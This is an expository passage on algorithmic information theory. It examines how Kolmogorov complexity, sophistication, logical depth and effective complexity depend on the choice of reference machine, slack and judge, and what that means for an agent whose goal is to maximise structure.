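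Much smaller machines are universal in a weaker sense. The best known has 2 states and 3 symbols. Alex Smith proved it universal, winning a prize Stephen Wolfram had offered for settling the question. Pratt (2008), in *Complexity of (Universal) Turing Machines*, explains how much the proof depended on the rules, which let Smith choose the encoding of the input and start with an infinite pattern on the tape. The usual definition requires the tape to be blank outside the input. In Smith's first version the pattern never repeated, though a machine with a single counter could write it. Pratt objected that adding a counter can make a non-universal machine universal, so some of the computing power might have come from the tape.

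Pratt also describes a machine whose size comes out as zero. It moves on one quarter of an infinite, blank, two-dimensional sheet, can detect the two edges, and writes nothing. Its distances from the edges work as two counters, and a machine with two counters can be universal. If size is the number of states times the number of symbols the machine may write, this machine's size is zero however many states it has.

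"Smallest" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the kind of tape, the starting pattern, the encoding and the way of counting. Even then, you can't tell from the number of parts how long the machine's programs are. Designers can simplify the machine by moving complexity into the encoding or the tape, whereas V moves complexity from the programs into the machine.

### Machines that mathematics can vouch for

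Calude proposes three other criteria of simplicity, all based on what a standard system of axioms can prove about a machine. The first is whether Peano arithmetic, a common set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove that the machine is universal. The other two concern the machine's halting probability, the chance that it stops when fed random bits. The second criterion is how many binary digits of this number the axioms of set theory can determine. They can determine only finitely many, and Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which they determine none. The third is whether Peano arithmetic can prove that the digits are random.

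For each criterion, Calude shows that some universal machines qualify and others don't. He offers the criteria as ways to rank machines, without claiming that they fix K, and at least the first can't. If Peano arithmetic proves that U is universal, it also proves that V and Z are, because both run U's programs after a fixed opening. The criterion excludes machines whose universality is hard to prove, and that difficulty has little to do with whether they favour particular strings. Calude notes that the type of encoding is essential to all three criteria.

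### Counting the outputs of small machines

Delahaye and Zenil look for naturalness by experiment. A string with a short program should turn up often when many different programs run, so they run every machine of a certain size and count how often each string comes out. They do this for all 4,096 Turing machines with 2 states and 2 symbols, and for all 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that change according to their own state and those of their two neighbours. Each machine runs twice, once on a background of zeros and once on a background of ones, for ten steps per bit of the string length they are studying.

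They treat a string, its reversal and its bit-by-bit opposite as equally complex and compare the resulting rankings. For three-bit strings, the two kinds of computer produce the same ranking: 000 and 111 are the most frequent, followed by 010 and 101, and then the other four. The table shows the rank correlation for longer strings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| String length in bits | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
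|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

They conjecture that as the machines grow, both rankings converge to the same limit. A natural model of computation would then be one that preserves this common ranking closely enough. A machine like Z would not qualify, because it puts the string of zeros in the wrong place.

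The agreement is limited evidence that two quite different formalisms share a notion of simplicity. If strings that become identical after reversing the order or flipping every bit are grouped together, the 4,096 strings of twelve bits form 1,056 groups, and the comparison at that length ranks only 11 of them. Delahaye and Zenil haven't proved any of their conjectures. They also expect random-looking strings, which a maximiser of K chooses among, to keep changing places at the bottom of the ranking.

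Two formalisms that people invented and found convenient may also agree because they share conventions, such as a tape of neighbouring cells that change step by step. Swapping the same two strings in the outputs of both formalisms would leave the correlation between those outputs unchanged.

Using random programs doesn't supply a neutral starting point either. The standard theory feeds a machine the results of fair coin tosses. In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, Sterkenburg (2017) proves that, across all suitable universal machines, a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten leads to the same class of distributions over strings as a fair one. The same is true of any other computable source of bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. So even if a fair coin treats all programs alike, that can't narrow down the choice of machine.

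### Solomonoff's defence of the choice

Ray Solomonoff, one of the three founders of the theory, came to think the search was a mistake. In *Algorithmic Probability* (2009), he recalls that he long saw the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw. He looked for an objective device, and when he thought he had found one, he realized that he "really didn't want it".

His reason is that prediction requires prior information as well as data, and the choice of reference machine encodes that information. Someone who expects a certain kind of pattern can choose a language in which such patterns have short programs. Scientists do this whenever they introduce a definition, because theories that use the new word become shorter. An objective machine, the same for every problem, could not include this knowledge.

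Solomonoff says that people who value objectivity can agree on a default machine, but that they lose accuracy by doing so. He compares two doctors, one who draws on medical school, reading and long experience with patients, and another who keeps to the textbooks and tries to suppress personal experience. He would rather defend the second doctor's decisions in court if he were a lawyer, but he would choose the first doctor if he were a patient. He had gone further in a 2003 report, whose abstract appears in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, where he held that good predictions usually need a different universal distribution for each field of problems.

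This is a strong argument about prediction, but it doesn't apply to goals. The experienced doctor is the better choice because the doctor's patients recover more often, which people can check. No such check exists for a machine that defines a goal, so nothing makes one agent's background knowledge a better basis for the goal than another's. Solomonoff also expects a scientist's prior information to grow over a lifetime. If an agent's goal depended on a machine that changed in the same way, the complexity of a library would fall as the agent learned what was in it, even though the books stayed the same.

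Rathmanner and Hutter suggest a related way to make predictions depend less on the machine, by putting everything already known, perhaps the whole of science, in front of the data. The combined string is so long that the choice of machine hardly affects the predictions. If an agent's goal measured complexity relative to existing knowledge, the agent would gain almost nothing by preserving a rainforest that the records already describe in full, since a short program could copy the description.

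### How far the impossibility goes

Müller proves that the chain on all universal machines has no stationary distribution, and that no restricted set of machines is the only one that works. These theorems don't establish his wider conclusion that every attempt to remove the additive constants must fail. That conclusion rests on the argument from renaming, which applies to any method that treats a machine and its renamed version alike, such as comparing interpreters.

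Methods that count states or outputs are different, because they read the tape in one fixed way, and the renamed version of a small machine may need many more states. These methods can therefore rank U above its renamed version, but only because someone has already chosen the formalism and the way to read it. No theorem rules out a good reason for that choice. One candidate is physical law, which may make some operations easier than others. The proposals based on the smallest machine, on provability and on output counts have failed so far in the weaker sense that nobody has given a reason for their starting conventions that everyone has to accept.

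Short interpreters in both directions reduce the dependence on the reference machine, as do Müller's restricted sets. People who agree on an encoding and a family of ordinary programming languages can fix K to within the length of the interpreters. They will then agree on which of two objects is more complex if the gap is large enough, though someone who rejects the encoding has no reason to accept the result.

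## Sophistication and logical depth as measures of structure

Even if everyone accepted the same reference machine, K would not be a good measure of organised structure, because it is highest for random noise. Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe* that the K of an organism's DNA sequence reflects what the need to survive leaves open, including "frozen accidents", evolutionary outcomes that could just as well have been different. A random sequence of the same length is not constrained by survival or anything else, so its K is higher.

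Defenders of organised complexity therefore want a measure that scores a million zeros and a million coin tosses low, and books and organisms high. Sophistication is meant to do this by counting the bits needed to describe an object's regularities, ignoring its random detail. Logical depth, on which Vidal and Delahaye build their ethics, counts the computing steps needed to produce the object from a short description. Both measures build on K, so they need a reference machine. They also add a free parameter called slack, the number of bits by which a description may exceed the shortest one and still count as good.

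### Separating structure from detail

In the 1970s, Kolmogorov proposed separating structural from random information (*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, 2026). His method describes a string x in two parts, a model that covers the regularities of x and the data that distinguish x from everything else that fits the model.

In the simplest version, the model is a finite set S of strings that includes x. The model's size, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that prints every member of S and halts. Given this list, x can be identified by its position, which takes log|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members and the logarithm has base 2. The whole description takes K(S) + log|S| bits. This total can't be much less than K(x), because the two parts and a few linking instructions form a program for x.

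The sophistication of x, at a slack of c bits, is the smallest K(S) among all the sets S that contain x and satisfy

K(S) + log|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

For a million zeros, the set that contains only this string is a good model, and a program of perhaps 50 bits prints it. For a string x of a million coin tosses, the set of all million-bit strings is a good model. The program that prints this set is also short, and giving the position of x in the set takes a million bits, which is about K(x). Both strings therefore have a sophistication of a few dozen bits. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) likewise explains that a random string has low sophistication despite its high complexity, because it has no structure to describe.

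The next example is a text in an invented language. The vocabulary has 1,024 words, each a random string of 20 bits, and the text consists of 50,000 words chosen at random, so it is a million bits long. An alphabetical list of the vocabulary takes about 11,700 bits. With the list, each word of the text takes 10 bits, so the whole text takes 500,000. With another 200 bits for instructions, K(x) is about 511,900 bits. The table compares four models of this text.

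| Set that contains the text | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the text |
|---|---|---|
| All strings of a million bits | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| All texts of this length in any vocabulary of 1,024 such words | 200 | 511,700 |
| All texts of this length in this vocabulary | 11,900 | 500,000 |
| This text alone | 511,900 | 0 |

The set of all million-bit strings gives a description almost twice as long as K(x), so it doesn't qualify. The other three models give nearly equal totals. Sophistication is the size of the smallest model whose total is within the slack, so it could be 200, 11,900 or 511,900, depending on a few bits of overhead. A linguist would probably call the vocabulary the structure of the text, which suggests 11,900.

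### How a change of machine changes the model

In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) argue that many published versions of this idea are unsound. The easiest version to criticize takes the model directly from the shortest program. *Meaningful Information* describes the shortest program on a universal machine as a code that names the machine to simulate, followed by that machine's input. One might then take the length of the code as the sophistication.

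A string's sophistication is the length of its model's description, which depends on how the universal machine numbers other machines. Bloem and colleagues consider a universal machine that names other machines with long rows of zeros, as in the proof of the invariance theorem. A machine that would normally take 400 bits to describe then needs a name too long to store in the observable universe. Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes, because programs can name one efficient universal machine and then use its shorter names for other machines. But that efficient machine then counts as the model for nearly every string, so nearly every string has the same sophistication. Excluding universal machines as models doesn't help, because sophistication then depends on how efficient the numbering is.

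The definition with K(S) avoids this problem. It measures a model by its shortest description on the reference machine, so changing the machine changes the size of any model by at most the additive constant. Bloem and colleagues show that two other problems remain.

One problem with sophistication is that a very general model can account for all the structure. If any program may serve as a model, the universal machine U can be the model for every string x, with the shortest program for x as the data. The combined length of model and data exceeds K(x) by a constant, and the model's length is the same for every string. On some reference machines, this constant is within the allowed slack, so no string's sophistication can exceed a fixed limit.

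The usual remedy is to accept only models that give an output for every input, which U doesn't do because some programs never halt. Bloem and colleagues counter this with a version of U that stops each program after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. This version always gives an output, and it agrees with U on every program that halts within that limit. They show that on some reference machines it is the model chosen for every ordinary string.

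The same trick works with finite sets. Take the set of all strings that k-bit programs print within the Ackermann limit. A short program can list this set, since it needs only k and the rule, and the set has at most 2ᵏ members. If the shortest program for x has k bits and finishes within the limit, then describing x by the set and its position in the set takes k bits plus a small overhead. The plot of a novel and the body plan of an animal then count as data instead of structure. In the invented language, the set of texts in any vocabulary has the same effect on a smaller scale, because it moves the vocabulary out of the model and into the data.

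The opposite problem is that the model can include all the information in x. Describing the set {x} takes about K(x) bits, and no more are needed to pick out x, so {x} nearly always qualifies as a model. Usually some model with a shorter description does too, but Bloem and colleagues show that, for any number of bits, there are reference machines on which every other model needs at least that many extra bits.

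One can build such a machine, W, in the same way as Z. Assume a marker distinguishes printed sets from single strings. W runs U's programs after one extra bit if they print a single string or a one-member set, but it requires 1,000 extra zeros before printing a larger set. If the slack is 100 bits, only {x} qualifies on W. Sophistication then roughly equals K, so random noise again ranks highest.

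These failures all occur because the slack is a threshold, and a constant of a few dozen bits, which hardly matters to the K of a long string, can push a model across it. Suppose that the slack is 100 bits and that, on some machine, the model covering any vocabulary gives a description 90 bits longer than K(x). The text then has a sophistication of 200. On a machine where the description is 110 bits longer than K(x), this model no longer qualifies. If the model with the specific vocabulary still qualifies, the sophistication jumps to 11,900. On W it is 511,900.

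*Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (2012), an earlier paper on a related measure, replied that the theories chosen by different machines differ in length by at most a constant. This bound holds for the K of any one model, but a different machine may select a different model. The paper also accepts that a model need not match what people consider essential. An optimal description of one particular three-legged horse might well put the three legs in the model, and the paper holds that this is correct if the horse is the only data. Bloem and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively.

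### Keeping the whole curve

Instead of fixing the slack, one can record the sophistication for every possible slack and use the resulting curve as the measure. The curve never rises, because increasing the slack can only add models. In the example, the curve would be at 11,900 bits until the slack reached 90 bits, then at 200. On the other machine, the drop would come at 110. At a slack of 100, sophistication differs by 11,700 bits between the two machines, but the curves are nearly the same, since shifting one sideways by 20 bits makes them match.

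Sophistication measured in this way is quite stable. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) summarises the results, most of them by Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi. One could look for the set with the fewest members, or the set in which x is most typical, instead of the shortest two-part description. Each criterion gives a curve from which one can compute the others, with an error proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. Replacing finite sets with probability distributions, or with functions that always give an output, also leaves the curve nearly unchanged. This version of the theory is therefore much less arbitrary than the version with a fixed slack.

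A logarithmic error can hide the structure people care about. For a million-bit string the logarithm is about 20, and the theorems allow an unspecified multiple of it, so an error of a few hundred bits is possible. In the invented language, the 11,900-bit vocabulary appears in the curve only while the slack is below about 100 bits. At higher slack, the curve looks like that of a string of coin tosses, so the part of the curve that doesn't depend on the machine has no trace of the vocabulary.

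The curves of some strings stay high far beyond this margin. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the curve can have essentially any falling shape. This is a problem for anyone who needs a quantity to maximize, because two curves can cross. Let A and B be strings of 600,000 bits, with K(A) = 500,000 and K(B) = 200,000. Suppose each string's only good model is itself until the slack is large enough to allow the set of all 600,000-bit strings.

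| Slack | Sophistication of A | Sophistication of B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| From 100,000 to 400,000 | near 0 | 200,000 |
| Above 400,000 | near 0 | near 0 |

A and B can't be ranked without choosing a slack, because neither string's curve is above the other's by more than the margin of error at every slack. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, prove that sophistication can also drop suddenly as the slack increases. For some arbitrarily long strings, raising the slack from c by a fixed multiple of log c reduces the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. They conclude that the sophistication of a string is a function of the slack, not a single number.

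Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow had earlier proposed coarse sophistication, which reduces the curve to one number, the smallest sum of slack and sophistication. A scores 100,000, at the slack where its sophistication collapses, and B scores 200,000, at no slack. But this ranking depends on counting a bit of slack the same as a bit of sophistication. If slack counted three times as much, A would score 300,000 and B would still score 200,000. Bédard objects that the formula also undervalues the most sophisticated strings. A 600,000-bit string with a complexity of 590,000 and no good model but itself has a coarse sophistication of only about 10,000.

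### Measuring by running time

Bennett instead considered how an object could have come about. He wanted a quantity that can only grow slowly, as the complexity of life did. He rejected several other measures because they rank objects wrongly or can increase too fast. A vat of nitroglycerine, for example, has more free energy (energy available to do work) than a human body. Distant parts of an animal share information, since its cells have the same genome, but smashing a pane of glass with a hammer also creates a huge amount of shared information within a moment, because the fragments have matching surfaces.

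Bennett's logical depth measures how long an object's shortest programs, or nearly shortest ones, take to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly, and a million coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program simply prints them. Bennett suggests that the second million digits of pi might be deep, since they look random and the known short programs for them take a long time, but nobody has proved that they are.

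Vidal and Delahaye use a version of depth based only on the running time of the shortest program, which makes it very unstable. The series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …) needs roughly 10^1,000,000 terms to give a million digits of pi, while Machin's formula gives them in about 10^12 steps. Suppose the program for the slow series is five bits shorter than the program for Machin's formula, and no other program is as short. The depth of the million digits is then more than 10^1,000,000 steps. On a reference machine that makes Machin's formula slightly easier to write, the depth is about 10^12 steps. Bédard notes that some strings have an extremely slow shortest program even though a very fast program is only slightly longer.

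Bennett avoided this by including slack in the definition. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives a form of his definition in which the depth of x at a slack of b bits is the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most b bits longer than the shortest one. With a slack of five bits or more, the million digits of pi have a depth of at most about a trillion steps on either machine.

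Bennett also gives a statistical version. If a computer runs random programs, an object is deep when nearly all of its chance of appearing comes from slow ones. An object is t steps deep with 10 bits of confidence if programs that finish within t steps contribute less than 1/1,024 of that chance. Bennett admits that the confidence parameter may seem a nuisance but considers it necessary, because any object could have come from a fast program that contained a copy of it. Like a significance level in statistics, the parameter sets how unlikely a quick origin must be before one rejects it. Bennett would choose a value that is safe "in the given context". Testing whether a fossil could have formed quickly provides such a context, but trying to maximise depth doesn't, because no hypothesis is under test.

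Slack improves the definition but doesn't make it stable. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013), Antunes, Souto and Vitányi argued that one extra bit of slack can reduce a string's depth enormously. In *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines* (2019), Vitányi repaired an error in a later proof of the result. For strings of n bits, the largest reduction from one extra bit grows with n faster than any computable function.

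Counting explains most of this. For every length n, there are strings whose shortest programs all run for longer than any computable limit. If we also allow programs a little more than n bits longer than the shortest, one that contains the string prints it almost at once. As the allowance grows one bit at a time, the depth must therefore fall from a huge value to a small one in about n steps, so at least one step must account for at least about 1/n of the fall.

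Bédard shows that the average running time of all programs for a string is always infinite, even if short programs count for more, so averaging does not avoid the need to choose a slack. The average is infinite because some programs waste more than 2ᴸ steps before printing the string, where L is the program's length, and this is enough to cancel out their small weight.

### Speed, parallel machines and the start of history

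The choice of reference machine affects depth more than it affects K, because machines differ in speed as well as in program length. Bennett's example is a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. Such differences can change which world an agent prefers if it maximizes total depth. Suppose one world contains an object with a depth of 100 steps, and another contains 50 objects with a depth of 10 each. The second world has the higher total, 500 against 100. On a machine that needs t² steps for every t, the first world has the higher total, 10,000 against 5,000.

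Logical depth also depends on whether the machine used to measure it is serial or parallel. Bennett raised this when Seth Lloyd asked whether the pull-tab of a beer can was as complex as the civilisation that produced it. On a parallel machine, a civilisation is deeper than the pull-tab only if it contains things that wouldn't plausibly come with making beer cans. On a serial machine the difference may be greater. For example, a thousand unrelated objects that each need 10^12 steps have a combined depth of about 10^15 steps on a serial machine, but only about 10^12 on a machine that can work on all of them at once. An agent trying to maximise depth would therefore gain by filling more planets with independent projects if it measured depth serially, but would gain almost nothing if it measured depth in parallel.

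A machine with an object built in can reduce that object's depth to almost nothing. Andreas Albrecht asked Bennett about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses H. Bennett replied that such a machine could not fairly be called simple, and that even on it K would change by no more than a constant. That constant is the information content of the genome, perhaps billions of bits. The change in depth has no such limit, because the time needed to compute the genome drops to almost nothing, however long it was before. Bennett says that depth becomes reasonably robust for strings longer than a few thousand bits, but he assumes that the machine is simple.

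Another parameter is the information that the computation starts with, which determines where an object's history begins. Vidal and Delahaye ask where that history begins for human beings. They answer that the problem isn't specific to their approach, since measures of the solar energy that went into an object also need a starting date. This is true, but it doesn't settle which starting point to use.

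In the theory, choosing a starting point means giving the program some auxiliary information. If the program gets a complete description of a newborn, the depth of the adult covers only the years since birth, but if it gets nothing, it must recreate evolution as well. Bennett's measure has no built-in date of origin. It uses the fastest good description that starts from nothing, so an old rock with an uneventful history is shallow, but almost everything people make is nearly as deep as life itself. Bennett says that the pull-tab probably made the ground it lay on almost as deep as the civilisation behind it, since nobody would expect a pull-tab without such a history. He thinks the Alhambra is deeper than the pull-tab, "but maybe not much".

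If an agent adds up the depths of separate objects, the point from which it measures depth can reverse their ranking. Suppose that simulating history up to the present takes 10^100 steps, making the Alhambra takes another 10^20, and making a pull-tab takes another 10^10. Measured from the beginning of history, each object has a depth of about 10^100, so a thousand pull-tabs have about a thousand times the total depth of the Alhambra. If the agent takes present civilisation as given, the Alhambra has a depth of 10^20 and the thousand pull-tabs have a total depth of only 10^13.

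Vidal and Delahaye's ethics protects people because killing them destroys depth, but the depth of dead things also weakens this protection. Bennett deliberately chose a measure that counts dead bodies, books and fossils as complex, because they could hardly exist without a long history. He says that bacteria are probably still deep immediately after they die, and become shallow only when they have decayed completely. He also suggests that not much depth is ever destroyed, because deep objects leave traces in their surroundings. If value is measured by depth from the beginning, a planet of ruins might be worth nearly as much as the civilisation that built them.

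Two objects can also be deep together when each is shallow alone. Bennett takes a deep string x and a random string r of the same length, and makes a string y by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a 1. Both r and y look like coin tosses and are shallow, but the pair is deep because anyone who has both can quickly recover x. If someone encrypts a library this way and keeps the key in another building, the two buildings have almost no depth when measured separately and as much as the original library when measured together. Vidal and Delahaye's choice between the depth of the whole and the sum of the depths of its parts therefore determines whether encrypting the library destroys nearly all of its value.

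### Where the two measures agree

Sophistication is measured in bits and depth in steps, so Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues convert steps into bits to compare them. The busy beaver function gives the longest time that any program of n bits can run before it halts. Its inverse converts a running time into the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long and then halts. When depth is expressed in this unit, the curves of depth and sophistication against slack agree up to a margin proportional to the logarithm of the string's length.

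One direction of the proof is short. If x has a good two-part description with a model of l bits, almost all the computing time goes into producing the model, since looking up x in the finished list is quick by comparison. The busy beaver function of l bounds the running time of any l-bit program that halts, so the depth in the new unit is at most about l.

For the other direction, suppose that a good program of k bits prints x and finishes before the slowest program of l bits that halts. Run all programs of k bits side by side and list their outputs in the order in which they finish. Whenever a program of l bits finishes, draw a line in the list. There are at most 2ˡ lines, so about l bits are enough to identify the segment between two lines that contains x. The outputs in that segment form a model of x. If the segment is large, picking out x takes more bits, but there can be few segments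 that large, so identifying the segment takes fewer. The total stays close to k.

This agreement is the best evidence that the two measures describe something real, since Kolmogorov and Bennett started from very different ideas. Effective complexity, a related measure based on probability distributions, agrees with both to the same precision. However, the margin can't shrink to a constant. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues prove that, at a fixed slack, some strings have a depth in the new unit nearly equal to their length, but a sophistication below a fixed bound.

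The conversion also removes nearly all the differences that a maximiser would care about. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had performed 10^20 steps a second since the Big Bang, the total would still be below 10^118 steps. A program that counts to 10^118 and stops is perhaps a hundred bits long. So any object with a good description that runs within that many steps has a depth of at most about a hundred bits in the new unit, whether it is a pebble or a library. The agreement concerns structure that takes far longer to compute than the universe has existed, as with the model based on the Ackermann function.

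The two measures can differ when the computation starts with auxiliary information. Bédard's example uses antistochastic strings, which have no good model except themselves until the slack is large enough to allow the set of all strings of their length. The strings A and B above are antistochastic. Alexey Milovanov proved that if an antistochastic string has n bits and complexity k, one can erase any n − k of its bits and still recover the whole string with only a few bits of extra advice.

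If such a string has a million bits and a complexity of 600,000, each half alone looks random and scores nearly zero on both measures. Given one half as auxiliary information, the other has a sophistication of about 100,000 bits, because rebuilding the string takes that much more information. Its depth is still about 600,000 in busy beaver units, because the rebuilding still takes just as long. Given the same half, the two measures therefore differ by a factor of six.

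Bédard traces the difference to information about the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. No program can answer this question in general, but a string can contain part of the answer. If the starting point contains such information, a short program can run for much longer before stopping than its length would normally allow. Otherwise, depth and sophistication still agree.

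Very sophisticated strings always contain a large amount of halting information. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues report a belief that such strings are unlikely to appear in a statistical experiment, and Bédard mentions that Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the field, doubts that they exist in the world. If Levin is right, the futures an agent can bring about all score close to zero on the measure that depth and sophistication share, so the goal of maximising structure gives the agent almost no basis for choosing between them. Bédard speculates that the universe does produce halting information, and that some apparent noise may consist of pieces of antistochastic strings. In that case, an agent that maximised the shared measure might prefer what looks like noise to a forest or a library.

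## Effective complexity and the judge who decides what counts as a regularity

Unlike sophistication and logical depth, effective complexity can take into account that the plot of a novel matters more than its misprints. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd wanted a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by complexity, and people usually call an object complex because of some of its features and disregard the rest. Gell-Mann called whatever decides which features count the "judge". The observer's choice is therefore part of the definition, and critics and defenders of the measure disagree about whether that is a flaw.

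### The procedure

Gell-Mann and Lloyd treat the object as one member of an ensemble of comparable objects. They count the features that members share as regularities and the features that vary as random. Y is the length of the ensemble's shortest description, and I is the ensemble's entropy. The sum of Y and I, called the total information, is approximately the average length of a description that specifies the ensemble and then the member.

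Gell-Mann and Lloyd keep only the ensembles whose sum is at or near the minimum, and define the object's effective complexity as the smallest Y among them. For a million coin tosses it is a few dozen bits, as with sophistication, because the ensemble of all million-bit strings qualifies. The judge sets conditions that the ensemble has to meet.

*Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) gives an exact definition of effective complexity. An ensemble qualifies as a good theory of a string x if it meets three conditions. The string must be typical of the ensemble, meaning that the ensemble gives it a probability of at least 2 to the power of −I(1 + δ), where δ is a small tolerance. The total information must be at most K(x) + Δ, where Δ is a slack like the one in sophistication. And the ensemble must belong to C, the set of ensembles that satisfy the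 judge. The effective complexity of x is the smallest Y of any ensemble that qualifies.

The test of typicality rules out theories under which the data would be far less probable than a typical outcome. Suppose a theory says that a coin lands heads nine times out of ten. A thousand tosses then have an entropy of about 469 bits, so a typical sequence has a probability of around 2⁻⁴⁶⁹. A sequence with 500 heads has a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁷³⁷, so it needs a different theory.

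Minimising the total information for x tells us little more than K(x) does. Ay and colleagues prove that the minimum lies between K(x)/(1 + δ) and K(x), up to a constant, and the ensemble containing only x always comes close to the upper bound. With δ = 0.1, the total can't fall much below 91% of K(x). Effective complexity differs from K(x) only because of the next step, the search for the smallest Y, which is where Δ and C matter.

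Each of δ, Δ and C is a free parameter, and C is by far the most flexible. *Between mechanical clocks and emergent flocks* (Gross, 2021) shows that the same string can count as simple or complex. Two telescopes each record 20 bits. One string alternates 0 and 1, and the other looks random. If the second telescope gives a different random-looking string every time, the natural ensemble is all strings of that length, which is easy to describe, so the string is simple. If it gives the same irregular string every time, the natural ensemble contains only that string. Describing it takes longer than "alternate 0 and 1", so the irregular string is more complex than the alternating one.

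In Gross's example, repeated observation, not personal taste, determines which ensemble to use. But someone still has to decide what counts as a repetition, such as whether the telescope must point in the same direction at the same hour. A whole future happens only once, so it can't be observed repeatedly.

### Five things a description depends on

Gell-Mann lists five things that affect the length of a description: the level of detail, the language, the knowledge and understanding the describer assumes, the coding scheme that turns the description into bits, and the computer that reads it. The last two are the encoding and the reference machine again, and their effect is bounded as long as short programs can translate between the alternatives.

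The level of detail can change the length of a description without any comparable limit, because no program could recover the position of every leaf in a forest from a list of its species. Shared knowledge can also change the length a great deal. A forester can write "mature beech wood" to another forester, but would need many pages to tell the same thing to someone who had never seen a tree.

The observer's knowledge affects estimates of complexity even for a plain string of bits. In an interview for Web of Stories, Gell-Mann gives the example of the second million bits of pi, which look random until somebody recognises them. The shortest known description then drops from about a million bits to a short program. This changes the best available estimate of K, but not K itself. Because K is uncomputable, anyone who measures a real object works with such estimates and can never be sure that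 they haven't missed a regularity.

### Neckties and birdsong

Gell-Mann uses neckties to explain the role of the judge. Most people compare the complexity of two ties by their patterns, so regimental stripes count as simple and a hand-painted design as complex. They ignore soup and wine stains. A dry cleaner may ignore the patterns and compare the stains, because the stains matter to the job.

Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to describe the design on a hand-painted tie and 50 bits to describe its one small stain. A plain blue tie takes 50 bits for the colour and 2,000 for a splash of red wine. A designer who counts only the design as regularity ranks the painted tie higher, by 5,000 to 50. A cleaner who counts only the stains ranks the blue tie higher, by 2,000 to 50. Neither has made a mistake, and they may share a reference machine, an encoding and a level of detail. The additive constant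 doesn't settle the disagreement, because it limits only differences that come from the choice of machine.

The judge need not be human or even alive. In Gell-Mann's example, a young bird that learns its song from an adult has to reproduce some features of what it hears and can ignore others, such as the rustle of leaves. A computer program that learns to sort recordings by species also separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. The song therefore has an effective complexity that doesn't depend on what humans find interesting, but anyone who uses that number still has to choose the bird as the judge over the program or the ornithologist.

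This makes the judge less arbitrary than the word suggests. Biologists can find out by experiment which features a bird responds to. The disagreement between the designer and the cleaner is also factual in this sense, since each could list the features that matter to them. But no experiment can show whose list to use when many judges take an interest in an object, or when none does.

### Why the judge cannot be dropped

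Gell-Mann and Lloyd warned against replacing the judge with a calculation over every possible ensemble: "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" The formal work mostly supports this warning.

Ay and colleagues first prove that nearly incompressible strings have an effective complexity of about the logarithm of their length. For a string of a million bits, that is some 20 bits plus smaller terms. Every other string scores about as low once the slack Δ is large enough. For a million-bit string with a Kolmogorov complexity K of 600,000 bits, a Δ of a little over 400,000 bits will do.

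A much smaller slack is enough for any object that a computer could produce in a reasonable time. This is because the ensemble of everything that short programs print within some enormous but easily described number of steps has a very short description. If a nearly shortest program for x finishes within that many steps, this ensemble is a good theory of x, and the effective complexity of x is tiny. Sophistication with the Ackermann limit failed for the same reason.

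The contrapositive of this result links effective complexity to logical depth. If the effective complexity of x exceeds roughly the logarithm of its length, every nearly shortest program for x must run for an astronomical time. The theorem applies to strings that meet a mild technical condition, as most do, and it requires a slack large enough to cover the overhead. Ay and colleagues illustrate "astronomical" with a tower of exponents, n to the power n to the power n and so on, with n levels. For a string with a shortest program of 600,000 bits, the tower has 600,000 levels. They compare the sudden jump in depth at the threshold to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

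Ay and colleagues prove that some strings do exceed the threshold. For every length, there is a string whose effective complexity is within a small fraction of that length, where the fraction depends on δ. So "every entity" was an exaggeration. But a novel, a genome or a rainforest would be an exception only if all of its short descriptions took longer to run than any computation the universe could have performed, and Bennett's slow growth law makes that extremely unlikely for an object with an ordinary history. Without a judge, then, a rainforest has about as little effective complexity as random noise.

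Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2011), in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, reach a similar result for strings produced by a stationary process, which generates symbols at random according to statistical rules that stay the same over time. The rules can be very complicated and may not be computable by any program. Ay and colleagues prove that if the slack grows in proportion to the length of the string, at any fixed rate such as 1%, almost every sequence from such a process becomes effectively simple once it is long enough, with an effective complexity of about the logarithm of its length.

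The proof uses the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a standard data compression method that needs no prior knowledge of the source. The ensemble consists of all strings of the given length that Lempel-Ziv compresses below a certain size. Describing it takes only the algorithm, the length and the size, and a long typical sequence from the process will be a member. The process's own rules may be very long, but if they have a finite description, its length is fixed, while the slack grows with the length of the sequence and eventually covers it.

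Ay and colleagues also define a version without Δ, modelled on coarse sophistication. It adds to Y the amount by which the total information exceeds K, and minimises the sum. This measure is also small, relative to length, for long typical sequences. They conclude that a measure meant to reflect the process's complexity needs something more, and suggest constraints like those Gell-Mann and Lloyd had proposed.

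These theorems don't rule out defining effective complexity without a judge, because they assume either a stationary source or a large enough slack. The history of life isn't stationary, and with a very small slack some ordinary objects may keep a high value. But when the slack is that small, the choice of reference machine can decide the outcome, as it can for sophistication.

### What the judge's conditions add

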